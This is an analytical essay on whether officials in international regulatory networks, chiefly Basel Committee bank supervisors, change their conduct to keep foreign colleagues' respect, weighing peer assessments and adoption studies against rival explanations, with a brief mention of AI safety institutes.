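# Do officials change their conduct to keep the respect of foreign colleagues? Evidence from regulatory networks and the prospects for AI safety institutes

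## The claim and how it can be tested

Officials who do the same job in different countries often know one another well. Bank supervisors, securities regulators, competition authorities and environmental inspectors sit on joint committees, train one another's staff and call one another when a problem crosses a border. Political scientists call a standing group of this kind a transgovernmental network. In it, officials of national agencies deal directly with their foreign counterparts, with little day-to-day direction from heads of government or foreign ministries. These networks have no courts or police, and much of what they produce is soft law, meaning agreed standards that member governments are not legally bound to follow.

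Governments often follow guidance from international groups of regulators that have no formal powers. One explanation is that officials who meet for years begin to care what the others think of them. On this view, they change what they do, and sometimes what their governments do, to protect their standing, meaning the esteem and influence they have among foreign colleagues in the same profession. If this is right, a group can change national policy without formal powers, which would matter most in fields where governments have agreed on few binding rules, such as artificial intelligence. Several governments now run AI safety institutes (whatever their official names), which test advanced AI systems and study their risks, and the institutes' staff have begun to meet much as bank supervisors do.

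### From states to officials

For a long time, students of world politics had little room for this idea because they treated each state as a single actor. Nye and Keohane (1971), in *Transnational Relations and World Politics*, described the standard view that only states matter, that they act as units, and that domestic groups affect the outside world only through their government's foreign policy. Keohane and Nye (1974), in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, examined one way in which states fail to act as units. They defined transgovernmental relations as direct dealings among parts of governments "not controlled or closely guided by the policies of cabinets or chief executives". They thought personal acquaintance between officials and disagreement between departments within one government made such dealings easier. An official who is losing an argument at home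 has a reason to look for allies in the equivalent department abroad, and Keohane and Nye saw international organisations as places where such coalitions could form.

Anne-Marie Slaughter, an international lawyer, later built a general theory of world order on these contacts. *A New World Order* sorts networks by whether they exchange information, help members enforce their laws across borders, or harmonise rules. Slaughter's central argument is that soft power among colleagues becomes hard power in each country. Members of a network cannot give one another orders, so they have to influence one another with everything "from expertise to endearments". At home, the same officials can license, fine, inspect and regulate, within the authority each already has.

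One reason an official might care so much about a foreign colleague's opinion is that few people at home can judge her work. Ministers and newspapers notice when a bank fails, but the people who can tell a good inspection from a poor one are mostly inspectors themselves, and many of them work abroad. They can become what sociologists call a reference group, the people against whom someone measures her own performance. Slaughter adds that members of a network soon learn who is competent and who keeps promises, and that a bad reputation brings "social and professional opprobrium rather than any direct sanction". A good reputation can help an official win a place on the committees that draft the codes. Colleagues abroad also give support. Slaughter's example is a chief justice of Zimbabwe who, while under siege, could see from his foreign peers' support that he was not alone.

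Slaughter acknowledges that she can prove little of this. She generalises from clusters of examples, and she writes that good evidence was lacking both on how far regulators' rules had converged and on whether networks had caused any convergence. Most of what she writes about reputation comes in the half of her chapter about what networks could do if governments used them more deliberately. Her book therefore gives reasons to expect that standing matters but does not test whether it does.

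### Three routes to the same decision

The most useful tool for testing this claim is a distinction from human rights law. *How to Influence States* (Goodman and Jinks, 2004) distinguished three ways in which states and institutions influence other states' behaviour: coercion, persuasion and acculturation. Goodman and Jinks's later book, *Socializing States*, replaced "coercion" with "material inducement", which is the better term here because it covers rewards as well as threats.

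A hypothetical supervisor decides how often banks in her mid-sized country must report their largest loans. They currently report monthly. After most of the agencies in her network begin to require weekly reports, she orders the same for her banks.

She might have signed because the regulator of a much larger country threatened to close its market to her banks if she refused. This would be material inducement, which means changing conduct because of rewards or penalties such as money, market access or sanctions.

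She might have signed because she was persuaded, meaning that argument or evidence changed her beliefs and she acted on them. For example, a colleague might have described to the meeting how a bank collapsed after doubling its lending to one property developer between two monthly reports. She might then have asked for the figures, had her staff run the same check on banks in her own country, and found two with the same problem.

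Or she might have signed because she was embarrassed. When the chair asked each agency in turn, hers was the only one still on monthly reports. Nobody said anything unkind, but she did not want to give the same answer in the autumn. She does not know whether weekly reports catch anything. This would be acculturation, in which an official adopts the group's conduct because of social pressure to fit in, without necessarily being convinced that it is right.

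Persuasion and acculturation are both forms of socialization, the process by which a newcomer adopts a group's norms, whether from conviction or social pressure. Material inducement is not a form of socialization, because a person can avoid a sanction without adopting the group's norms.

The order reads the same in all three stories, which is the main difficulty in finding out why the supervisor signed it. Goodman and Jinks (2005) accept this in *International Law and State Socialization*. They argue that because every mechanism ends in changed behaviour, a researcher needs further evidence, and they look for a gap between what people do in public and what they do in private. If the supervisor publishes her order but her inspectors leave the weekly reports unopened, she was probably not persuaded. Adopting an international standard on paper without applying it is called mock compliance, and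 Goodman and Jinks treat such gaps in general as a sign of acculturation.

The gap between signing a rule and following it is less distinctive of acculturation than Goodman and Jinks suggest. A supervisor who signed the order under threat would also leave the reports unopened if the foreign regulator checked only the order's text. The gap is therefore evidence against persuasion, but it does not by itself show whether she acted from embarrassment or under threat. It can also be absent where acculturation did occur, since Goodman and Jinks stress that acculturation is a process, not an outcome, and can end in full acceptance. They describe several ways in which a shallow reform may deepen. People at home start to quote the new rule back at the officials who announced it. An official who praises a rule in public may talk herself into believing in it. Other members of the group also learn over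 time that a published rule proves little, so the next member has to do more to earn the same credit. In the invented case, colleagues would start asking how many reports the supervisor's staff had read instead of whether she had signed the order.

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, who studied Chinese arms control diplomats, draws finer distinctions within these categories, separating mimicking, social influence and persuasion. A newcomer who mimics copies a group's forms and routines because that is the easiest way to get by in an unfamiliar place. Social influence works through praise and disapproval, so it needs an audience whose opinion the newcomer values. The distinction matters for the claim about standing. If the supervisor used her colleagues' reporting template because it was the only one available, she was mimicking, and her standing had nothing to do with it.

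In his work on European institutions, Jeffrey Checkel distinguishes people who play a role from people who are convinced. An official who plays a role does what the group expects of a good member, whether or not she agrees, while one who is convinced has come to think the conduct right. A supervisor may play a role sincerely for years, and a researcher could tell that she was not convinced only if her setting changed.

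### The five links

The claim that officials change their conduct to keep the respect of foreign colleagues consists of several claims, all of which must be true.

1. *Officials meet often enough for their foreign colleagues to become a reference group.* Goodman and Jinks expect conformity to rise with the importance of the group, with its size, and with how much exposure a person has to it. A yearly conference to which each agency sends a different delegate offers very little exposure.
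2. *They value the group's esteem.* Some officials plan a career in the profession and want to be asked to chair things. Others are on a two-year posting and care mainly about the minister who will decide on the next one.
3. *Colleagues can see an official's conduct, and agree on what good conduct is.* Either half can fail. Inspections happen behind closed doors, and in a young field the experts may still disagree about what a competent inspection involves. A written code helps with the agreement, and does nothing for the visibility.
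4. *Esteem depends on that conduct.* Colleagues may admire a delegate for her drafting, her languages, her company at dinner or the size of the agency behind her. If so, she can keep their respect while her agency ignores the standard.
5. *The official has enough discretion at home to act.* She can sign the order herself, or she can talk round the people who sign it.

A chain like this can be much less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each of the five links held four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The links are surely not independent, because a group that meets often will also see more of its members' conduct. Still, it is easy to find evidence for one link, such as warm friendships among delegates, and mistake it for evidence of the entire claim.

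### Other reasons why officials end up alike

Agencies in the same network often do come to resemble one another, and standing is only one candidate for the cause.

The alternative explanation most flattering to officials is learning, in which they copy their peers because the peers' experience shows that a policy works. Researchers usually mention learning together with emulation, which means copying a policy because it is what respected peers do. Learning is a rival to the claim that officials change their conduct to keep their peers' respect, while emulation is similar to that claim.

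Officials who join a group may already have agreed with it, in which case the group changed nobody. This is called a selection effect. Agencies tend to send people who like international work, and reform-minded governments may join earlier than others. Comparing members with non-members would then show a large difference that the meetings did not cause.

Market pressure works through investors, lenders and trading partners, who may charge a country more, or avoid it, if its rules look weak. Powerful states can also apply pressure. Kal Raustiala studied securities, competition and environmental regulators, and Slaughter relies on his study. Raustiala found that rules spread through networks from stronger regulators to weaker ones, and he expects the most convergence where one agency dominates its field. He also points to another material motive: the more agencies share information and enforcement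 on compatible terms, the more each member gains from being compatible.

These explanations predict different conduct when peers cannot see it, when the official moves to another post, and when deviation carries a material penalty.

| If the cause is | Peers cannot see the conduct | The official changes post | A material penalty comes or goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Conduct slips towards whatever peers can check | The old office drifts unless the successor joins the group; the official drops the practice once another audience matters more | Little change, since officials conformed with no money at stake |
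| Learning | Conduct continues | The official takes the practice along; the old office keeps it if the evidence convinced others there | Little change |
| Selection effect | Conduct continues, and began before membership | The official takes the practice along; the old office follows the successor's own views | Little change among members |
| Market pressure | Conduct continues if investors can see it | The successor does the same | Conduct follows the penalty |
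| Powerful states | Conduct continues if the powerful state can check it | The successor does the same | Conduct follows the penalty, and the interest of the state behind it |

Learning and selection look nearly identical in the table. They differ in timing, so a researcher needs to know what the official thought and did before the first meeting. Conduct that colleagues cannot see is probably the best test of standing, but it is hard to study because researchers often cannot see it either. Cases with a large material penalty are the least informative, because officials threatened with losing market access may care what their colleagues think but conform only because of the threat.

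Much of the evidence for the power of networks comes from such mixed cases. Slaughter cites the World Bank's rules on public purchasing as an example of how far soft law can spread. The Bank wrote them for its own use, but its staff later advised the United Nations body that drafted a model purchasing law, and more than 20 countries drew on that model for their own legislation. However, the Bank had also written its rules into every loan agreement, so some of those governments had first encountered them as a condition of a loan. Similarly, American competition authorities have posted staff abroad, in countries from Poland to New Zealand, and foreign legislators considering a competition law often ask them for comments. Mexico moved towards the American model, while countries across Europe converged on that of the European Union. Slaughter notes that foreign governments asked for the help,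 often because they were building an agency from nothing and wanted a model that worked. American officials gave it, she adds, because compatible foreign regulators make their own work easier. Power and learning can explain most of this, and it is unclear whether standing added anything.

Slaughter also describes what she calls informed divergence, in which officials learn from their foreign colleagues that they are outliers, think it over, and keep their position. In her hypothetical example, American judges learn at an international conference that nearly all their counterparts allow bans on hate speech, and then rule, with reasons, that American constitutional tradition requires otherwise. If foreign colleagues respect such a ruling, their esteem depends on the quality of the reasoning and not on conformity, and a concern for standing would push officials to argue well but not to agree.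 Anyone testing the claim therefore has to find out what happened to officials who openly refused to conform.

### Do states have feelings to hurt?

The best-known objection to Goodman and Jinks came from Alvarez (2005), a fellow international lawyer, who wrote in *Do States Socialize?* that organisations "do not 'socialize'; people do". He called their article "pop psychology without people" because a theory about embarrassment and belonging needs people who can be embarrassed, and he found hardly any in it.

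His evidence was a study by the legal historian Brian Simpson of how Britain dealt with the Genocide Convention, the 1948 treaty that obliges states to prevent and punish genocide. Britain had just helped to defeat a genocidal regime and had no wish to commit genocide itself, yet it nearly voted against the draft and did not ratify the treaty until 1970. Simpson's archival research shows that two departments disagreed for most of that time. The Foreign Office worried about the country's reputation. The Home Office worried about Parliament, and that a foreign government would one day use a charge of genocide to demand the extradition of a political enemy. Individuals mattered a great deal, including a Member of Parliament who kept pressing the issue, but the officials changed their position only after a new Labour government intervened.

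Alvarez drew several objections from this. Goodman and Jinks had given no role to bureaucratic habit, personalities or legal doctrine, all of which shaped the outcome. Twenty years is also a long time for social pressure to take effect. And the British officials would have said that they were weighing costs and benefits for Britain, which Alvarez suspects would have been true of most serious decisions. Defenders of the theory need to explain either how an unconscious pressure to conform operates on people who spend their days drafting arguments, or why officials who feel the pressure conceal it. Interviews are therefore weak evidence for or against the theory, because officials will tend to cite the national interest whether they signed out of embarrassment or after studying the figures.

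Goodman and Jinks conceded the main point, that states as such are not coerced, persuaded or acculturated. They wrote that "state practice ultimately reflects the socialization of relevant individuals", and that it remains to be found out which individuals are socialized, how, and under what conditions. They kept their position on method, arguing that someone who studied the making of a hundred constitutions up close would find a hundred different stories and might miss that the constitutions have grown more and more alike. As for the delay, they thought that twenty to forty more years might be a reasonable time to build a global culture of human rights, and that the durability of acculturation makes up for its slowness.

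They also found support for their own view in Simpson's archives. In 1948 a Home Office minute described Britain's negative line on the genocide treaty as "dangerously near unsupportable". The attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, warned the foreign secretary that unless Britain voted in favour, it would be in a minority with the Slav states and South Africa, open to criticism in the Assembly and at home. The government voted in favour. The exchange shows little sign of material threats or of any new argument about genocide.

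This is decent evidence that officials dislike being outliers. It is weaker evidence for the claim about standing, because Shawcross was worried about Britain's reputation and, as far as the telegram shows, not about his own among foreign lawyers. A diplomat's reputation can rise even while her country's falls. She may defend an unpopular national position so skilfully that colleagues think more of her, or win their affection by privately agreeing that her government is being absurd.

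A claim about individual officials avoids the part of Alvarez's objection that concerns persons, because officials have colleagues, careers and feelings, and researchers can identify them and establish when they met. His point about bureaucracy still applies in full. In Britain, the Foreign Office was the department most exposed to foreign opinion and wanted to join the treaty, but it lost the argument for two decades. Any influence foreign colleagues had on the Foreign Office did not extend to the Home Office. In 1955 a Foreign Office official complained in a minute that his department would have recommended joining long ago, but for "solid obstruction of the kind that only the Home Office can produce".

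Showing that an official's standing abroad changed a government's conduct also requires evidence about what happened at home. The official must have taken a position that she or her office would not otherwise have taken. She must also have had the authority to carry it out, or have persuaded the people who did. In that case, they must have given way because of her and not because an election or a crisis had changed their minds. Foreign esteem may make persuasion harder if colleagues at home suspect that she now speaks for the network. The best evidence is files and dated drafts, followed by comparisons between similar agencies with different degrees of independence. The claim is easiest to test where one agency can decide alone, as the invented supervisor could when she signed her order, and hardest where several ministries must agree.

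## Bank supervisors and the Basel standards

Bank supervisors have been writing common rules through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision for about fifty years, without the power to impose them on one another. Central bank governors from the largest financial centres set up the committee in the 1970s. It now has 45 members, nearly all of them central banks or supervisory agencies, from 28 jurisdictions. The committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* puts those jurisdictions' share of the world's banking assets at 90%.

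Members decide by consensus, and no treaty gives their decisions legal force. A Basel standard binds banks only after a member's own agency or legislature has written it into national rules, and a delegate who does nothing to get it adopted at home breaks no law. Consensus also makes peer influence harder to detect, because a delegation that can block a standard will usually have negotiated the removal of the parts it could not accept. When it later complies, it may only be doing what it already wanted to do.

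The standards mainly concern capital, which is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses before the bank's lenders and depositors lose money. Supervisors measure it against the bank's assets, weighted by risk:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

With a minimum ratio of 8%, a €100 million loan with a risk weight of 100% needs €8 million of capital. A mortgage portfolio of the same size with a weight of 35% needs only €2.8 million. Bankers dislike raising capital because it dilutes the return to each shareholder, so a lower weight is worth money to them. Each country therefore has a reason to want strict weights for other countries' banks. The Committee issued its first capital standard, Basel I, in 1988 and the far more complicated Basel II in 2004. It agreed Basel III in stages between 2010 and 2019, in response to the financial crisis of 2007–08.

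### Supervisors grading supervisors

After the crisis the Committee began to check whether its members had adopted the standards they had agreed to. Under its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, a team of supervisors from other countries compares a member's rules with the Basel text and grades them as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The Committee then publishes the grades. In October 2025 it renamed the third grade "partially non-compliant", a milder term, for clarity.

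In reports published in December 2014, the Basel Committee gave the United States its second-highest overall grade (*Assessment of Basel III regulations*, 2014) and the European Union its second-lowest (*Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union*, 2014). According to the US report, the review there took more than a year. US officials first filled in a questionnaire about their own rules. The foreign assessors visited twice and spoke to two of the largest American banks. A separate review team, a peer review board and the full Committee then checked the assessors' findings.

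| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Team leader | Head of the Swiss supervisor | A deputy head of the Canadian supervisor |
| Assessors came from | China, the European Commission, Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom | Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland, the United States |
| Compliant | 7 components | 8 components |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 2 (securitisation; standard method for market risk) | 1 (banks' own models of credit risk) |
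| Non-compliant | 0 | 1 (counterparty credit risk) |
| Overall grade | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant |

Europeans were helping to grade the United States while an American was helping to grade Europe. Officials rarely face such an expert audience, and these officials would soon be meeting with the same people again. Every other jurisdiction the Committee had reviewed by then had been found compliant. Outsiders noticed the results too, as the title of Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* suggests.

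The assessors found that US regulations left out many of the detailed requirements for banks that estimate credit risk with their own models, because the American agencies relied on supervision to impose them. On 18 November 2014, before the review had finished, the agencies proposed writing a number of these requirements into the rules. Under an existing procedure, the Committee moved the cut-off date to the end of the month so that the proposal would count. The assessors wrote that they would otherwise have graded the component covering these requirements more severely.

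The agencies adopted the amendments in July 2015. One amendment requires a bank with several rating systems to document why it assigns a borrower to one rather than another, and a second requires an internal audit of the models at least once a year. In the Basel Committee's *RCAP jurisdictional assessments*, the agencies said they had nothing further to report for 2018. The authorities under review supply these follow-up reports themselves (Basel Committee 2017), so after the assessment their foreign colleagues depend largely on what a member chooses to tell them.

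This episode is probably the best evidence that colleagues' opinions influence the Committee's members. The agencies acted on points their peers had raised, in the last weeks of the peer review, and the Committee could impose no penalty beyond the grade. It is weaker evidence that officials were protecting their standing, because the assessors may have persuaded them that the gaps mattered. The amendments also look undemanding, since they changed little for the banks if examiners already required most of these things.

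Europe's worst grade was for its rules on derivatives. When a bank has a long-term contract with a company, such as an agreement to swap interest payments, the contract loses value if the company's finances weaken, even if the company never defaults. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against the risk of such losses, which supervisors call credit valuation adjustment (CVA) risk. EU law exempts contracts with several kinds of customer, including many ordinary companies.

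European officials did not deny the deviation. In their formal response, printed in the European volume of the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014), they commended the assessors' "rigour and professionalism" but disputed several findings. On CVA, they pointed out that the Committee had just decided to rework its own requirements, and argued that changing EU law before they knew the result was hard to justify. This looks much like Slaughter's informed divergence, in which officials learn that they are outliers and respond with reasons.

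The EU kept the exemption even after the argument for waiting no longer applied. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the agency through which the EU's national supervisors work together, recommended removing it when the EU was preparing to adopt the final Basel III rules, according to A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Advice on EU Implementation of Basel III*. Yet in November 2025 the EBA was still checking how national supervisors handle the contracts with foreign companies that banks may leave out of the calculation, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA issues follow up peer review report* (2025). EU legislators also kept a discount on the capital that banks hold against loans to small and medium-sized firms, as the Bundesbank's *The EU banking package* explains. The assessors had called that discount an "important departure from the letter and the spirit" of the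 Basel minimum.

The contrast arose largely because the American agencies could amend their own regulations, while European supervisors could only advise on capital rules, which are EU legislation. But legislation also constrained the American agencies. One of the two bad American grades arose because the Dodd-Frank Act, the law Congress passed after the crisis, bars the agencies from using credit ratings in the way the Basel rules on securitisation required. The agencies defended their alternative as more conservative on average, and promised to consider an amendment once the Committee had revised its own framework. In both cases, the officials who had to face their foreign colleagues lacked the fifth link, enough discretion at home.

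### Costs that fall unequally

Cost is the other obvious explanation, and the international lawyer Pierre-Hugues Verdier had offered it before the Committee gave any grades. His article, introduced in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009), disputes Slaughter's optimism about networks. Verdier expects them to work where everyone gains from having the same rule, as with a common reporting form, but to fail where a rule costs some countries much more than others or where a member can profit by quietly cheating. Regulators answer to governments and industries at home, and a network cannot compensate the losers or punish the cheats.

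*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009) defends networks against Verdier's claim, which it restates more bluntly as the view that they are "basically ignorable". It cites bank capital rules as one of the achievements that count against that view. Verdier (2013) pointed out that regulators had detailed accords on bank capital for decades while making negligible progress on insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies.

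The EU's decision to keep the CVA exemption fits Verdier's argument well. The exemption could save EU banks €18.2 billion, according to an EBA estimate reported in *CVA exemption in Basel III could save EU banks more than €18bn*. The same study estimated that the banks would need €135.1 billion in extra capital if the EU adopted the reforms in full. By contrast, the changes the United States made after its review were mostly to documentation.

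The final Basel III rules test the argument on a larger scale. Members of the Basel Committee had agreed to have them in force by 1 January 2023, with five more years to phase in some parts. The Committee reports that by 30 September 2026 three quarters of the member jurisdictions had published rules adopting all of them, and that banks were applying the full set in 47%. (The count leaves out Russia, whose status has not changed in the Committee's records since 2021.) The revised rules on credit risk and operational risk apply in around 85% of jurisdictions, the CVA rules in nearly 70%, and the market risk rules, which govern banks' trading, in more than 40%. All but a few members have announced that banks must apply everything by April 2027.

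These figures count against the view that networks simply fail when costs are unequal. The output floor, which limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models, is among the rules that now apply in about 85% of jurisdictions. It falls hardest on countries whose banks rely most on such models, yet nearly all members have put it into force. The delay on market risk fits Verdier's argument better, since large trading banks compete directly across borders and no government wants to burden its own first. Members seem to respond to unequal costs mainly by adopting standards late and making exceptions, and they seldom abandon a standard outright. The Committee also adjusts its standards to accommodate members. It reworked the CVA requirement that the EU had refused to apply in full, and it introduced a lower risk weight for loans to smaller firms, though EU legislators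 kept their own discount as well.

In 2014 the United States and the EU fell short of the Basel standards, while smaller members such as Singapore and Switzerland were compliant. Concern for standing does not easily explain this difference, because officials from the largest markets should feel their colleagues' disapproval as much as anyone else. Foreign banks cannot easily avoid New York or Frankfurt, so American and European authorities could tolerate a poor grade. Authorities in small financial centres had less freedom to do so, because their banks need licences abroad. China was also compliant, which fits this pattern less neatly.

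The US Government Accountability Office's *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025) noted that the United States had still not implemented the final standards in March 2025, more than two years after they were due. The missing parts included the new rules on market risk, operational risk and credit risk weights, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment letter on the federal banking agencies Basel finalizations proposals*. In *Modernizing the Basel Committee's RCAP*, Carney (2025) argued for the American Bankers Association that assessors of countries' compliance should recognise outcomes instead of working through a checklist.

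A European public official quoted in Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) said that the Committee's latest report on implementation confirms that the EU "has achieved compliance". That claim is premature, at least if compliance means a pass from foreign assessors. The Committee's regular implementation reports track whether members have adopted rules, and it grades the content of those rules separately. The Committee is due to assess the EU's new leverage rules in the second quarter of 2027 and the EU's risk weights in the second quarter of 2029.

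### Countries that had promised nothing

Most of the world's bank supervisors have no seat on the Basel Committee and no duty to adopt anything it publishes. Many adopt its standards anyway, and because they had no part in negotiating the text, their reasons are more revealing than those of members.

Jones and Zeitz (2019), in *Financial convergence in the financial periphery*, gathered data on the adoption of Basel II in 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee. They divided the standard into ten components and scored each jurisdiction by how many it had adopted. Eight components are methods of calculating capital for credit, operational and market risk, some simple and some dependent on banks' own models. The other two cover supervisors' reviews of individual banks and what banks must disclose to the public. By 2015, 71 of the jurisdictions had adopted at least one component, and the mean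 score was 3.52. Most preferred the simpler methods, but Norway, Taiwan, Serbia and Bolivia reported adopting all ten components.

A high score on this index does not mean better supervision, because several components are alternative methods for the same calculation, and a supervisor whose banks have no use for models has no reason to allow them. For about 80 of the countries, the data are supervisors' own survey answers, though spot checks of national legislation generally confirmed them.

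Pressure from international lenders cannot easily explain the spread of Basel II. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank had promoted Basel I everywhere, but their advice on Basel II was inconsistent. Belize said in the survey that it was not implementing the standard on the direct advice of the IMF, while in francophone West Africa the IMF strongly favoured adoption.

Jones and Zeitz therefore looked at whom each supervisor was connected to. Their tool is the spatial lag, which despite its name has little to do with distance. It is the average score of the countries to which a given country is linked:

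lag = (sum of linked countries' scores) ÷ (number of linked countries)

Suppose the invented supervisor from the previous section belongs to networks with three other countries, which have adopted 2, 4 and 6 components. Her spatial lag is the average, 4. The number of partners doesn't affect the lag, so five partners with two components each give a lag of 2, and a single partner with ten gives a lag of 10. The researchers then ask whether countries with a higher lag in one year have adopted more components in the next, after allowing for other differences between them.

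They calculated a separate lag for each of four kinds of link, and a fifth for trading partners as a placebo. If Basel II spread only because open economies copy one another in general, the trade lag should predict adoption as well as the banking lags do. They also controlled for financial sector depth, foreign investment, democracy, corruption, central bank independence, banking concentration, recent IMF programmes and world region. The estimates below come from models that include all five lags.

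| Link | Two countries count as linked if | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer network | Their supervisors share at least one of 12 international networks | 1.085 more components for each extra component among peers; significant | Not significant |
| Domestic banks abroad | A bank from the adopting country operates in the other | 0.572 more components; significant | Not significant |
| Foreign banks at home | A bank from the other country operates in the adopting country | Significant on its own, not beside the other links | Close to significant |
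| Competition for capital | They have the same sovereign credit rating | Little evidence of an effect | About 0.28 more components; significant |
| Trade (placebo) | The other country is a major trading partner | Not significant | Not significant |

In the example, if the supervisor's three partners had adopted 3, 5 and 7 components instead of 2, 4 and 6, her lag would have been 5 instead of 4. The 2008 estimate implies that her own country would then have adopted about one more component. (The 2013 figure for capital is a conversion. Jones and Zeitz report 0.834 components for a difference of three among competitors.)

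The networks' lead looks somewhat larger in the raw numbers than it is, because averages over many network partners vary less than averages over a few host countries. A one-standard-deviation difference in the network lag is associated with a difference of about 0.93 of a component, compared with 0.73 for banks abroad. Domestic conditions matter about as much. The figure is 0.96 for concentration in the banking sector and 0.9 for perceived corruption.

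### How much of the network effect is standing?

The 2008 result is what the claim about standing predicts, and the placebo makes it more credible. The control for region does too, because most of the networks are regional and neighbouring countries resemble one another for many other reasons. Regional membership also limits one kind of selection effect, since supervisors join the Caribbean group because they are in the Caribbean, not because they favour Basel II.

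Still, an estimate above one calls for caution, because it would mean that supervisors do more than match their peers. If every country responded this way, small differences would grow with each round until countries reached the limits of the index. The true effect may well be below one, and part of the estimate probably reflects shared causes that the controls miss, such as the same consultants or the same regional banks lobbying several governments. Jones and Zeitz report that large South-East Asian banks publicly urged other regulators in the region to follow Malaysia in adopting Basel rules.

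The result also disappeared in the main model for 2013. By then the Committee had expanded to include Argentina, Brazil, China and South Korea, and the number of countries outside it in the data had fallen from 96 to 65. Jones and Zeitz think that the smaller economies still outside cared more about competing for investment. The crisis may also have discredited Basel II, which would have weakened imitation whether supervisors had been learning from their peers or trying to look like them. The officials most eager for foreign esteem in 2008 could also conceivably have been those who hoped for a seat on the Committee and then got one.

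The evidence for the network effect is stronger in the paper's alternative models, which allow for countries influencing one another at the same time. In these models, the network effect is significant in both years and the effect of banks abroad disappears. Some of them include the Committee's own members, but the placebo is also significant in those, so they are weak evidence. The models restricted to non-members are more persuasive because the network effect remains and the placebo is not significant. On balance, supervisors who shared a network probably did influence one another's rules, though nobody has measured well by how much.

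Minutes and agendas show regulators comparing experiences of putting the standards into practice, which suggests learning. Jones and Zeitz conclude that regulators were "learning from and perhaps emulating" their counterparts, and mention that a network may look down on a member who fails to deliver. The data cannot distinguish between learning, emulation and concern about peers' disapproval. The study compares countries in two single years and does not follow any official before and after she joined a group. It also treats a country that chairs a working party as no more linked than one that rarely attends, although results were broadly similar when the researchers counted the number of networks shared.

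The rival links are not purely commercial either. A supervisor whose banks open branches abroad has to deal with the host country's supervisors, who want to know that she is competent before they let her banks in. The US Federal Reserve may license a foreign bank only if its home authorities supervise it comprehensively, and for years American and European regulators treated Basel standards as a convenient sign of such supervision. Her standing with these colleagues would matter to her, but so would the licence, and there is no way to separate the two motives in this case.

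### Central bankers, politicians and banks

Case studies can provide more direct evidence of motives. Jones (2020), in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, brought together research on eleven cases in Africa, Asia and Latin America. A summary of the project by the Global Economic Governance Programme at Oxford University lists professional standing among the reasons why politicians, regulators and large banks in developing countries adopt international standards. But when the summary discusses each group separately, it describes regulators as having internalised the standards as best practice for preventing a crisis. A supervisor who applies the standards out of that conviction would continue to do so even if her foreign colleagues lost interest in them.

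Officials' professional world seems to have mattered most in the West African Economic and Monetary Union. Its eight countries share a central bank, and Ouseni Illy and Seydou Ouedraogo, in their chapter on the union, credit central bankers with driving adoption. A regional central bank is more independent of any one government than a national agency is, so its officials were unusually free to act on what their profession admired. But the IMF was also pushing for Basel II in the region, so central bankers would have written much the same rules whether they wanted the respect of foreign experts or good relations with a lender.

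Ethiopia, another of the eleven, kept to rules modelled on Basel I. Its government used the banks to direct credit towards its development plans and kept foreign banks out for decades. Local banks had no branches abroad to protect, and political leaders had reason to avoid rules that might weaken their control over lending. Ethiopian supervisors had little room to act on whatever they thought of their foreign colleagues. Jones (2020), in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, finds similar obstacles more widely: politicians who fear losing control over credit, regulators who doubt that complex standards are workable or desirable, and small domestic banks that object to the cost.

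The West African and Ethiopian cases differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of supervisors' standing with foreign colleagues. The comparison does suggest that supervisors' professional ambition can influence regulation only where politicians allow it.

When officials publicly explain why they follow the Basel standards, they usually name an audience other than their peers. Jones describes how Iran's central bank governor announced in January 2016, three days after governments had lifted economic sanctions, that he would move quickly to adopt the latest ones. He wanted to reassure foreign banks and companies. An executive director of the Reserve Bank of India, whom Jones and Zeitz quote, warned that any deviation from global standards would hurt the country's reputation and put its banks at a disadvantage abroad. Such officials may also care about their standing with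 foreign colleagues, but their statements show that it is easy to confuse this with a reputation among investors, which would not support the claim that officials change their conduct to keep their colleagues' respect.

### Rules on paper

All the evidence so far concerns published rules. Capital rules are unusually easy to adopt without applying, because the capital ratio depends on the loan losses a bank reports. A bank with 1,000 of risk-weighted loans and 80 of capital reports a ratio of 8%. If borrowers will never repay 30 of those loans, the bank's real capital is 50 and its ratio is about 5.2% (50 ÷ 970). If the supervisor lets the bank record the bad loans as sound, a foreign reader of her rulebook could not detect any failure to comply with the standard.

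Mock compliance happens in rich countries as well as poor ones. Jones and Zeitz cite several studies of it among the Committee's own members, including Hyoung-Kyu Chey's work on Japan between 1998 and 2003. They also acknowledge that their index may not reflect what supervisors enforce. If it does not, part of the network effect may be supervisors copying one another's announcements.

The Committee's mutual assessments would not catch the bank in the example. The assessors of the United States wrote that their review did not cover how well banks classify their loans, how much capital individual banks hold or how effectively the authorities supervise them. IMF missions look at some of this separately. A supervisor who cares about her grade therefore has a strong reason to fix her regulations and a much weaker one to enforce them when her banks object. We would expect this if she wanted her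 foreign colleagues' respect and they could see her regulations but not her enforcement. But she would do the same to impress investors who read the same published grades.

### When the respected rule is the wrong one

Colleagues can also reward a supervisor for adopting standards that her country would be better off without. The Committee wrote Basel II and III for large international banks with complicated businesses. A low-income country may have a dozen small banks that take deposits and lend to traders and farmers. If its supervisor assigns her few trained examiners to check risk models, they have less time to read loan files. Jones argues that the gap between the international standards and the rules that would suit a country best is widest in low-income countries, which have almost no say in the drafting.

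Supervisors have a selfish reason to accept standards that fit poorly. As Jones and Zeitz point out, a regulator who followed international best practice is partly protected from blame if a bank later fails, unlike one who designed simpler rules. Peers strengthen this incentive if they admire the number of components adopted, which is easier to compare at a meeting than good judgement about which ones to leave out.

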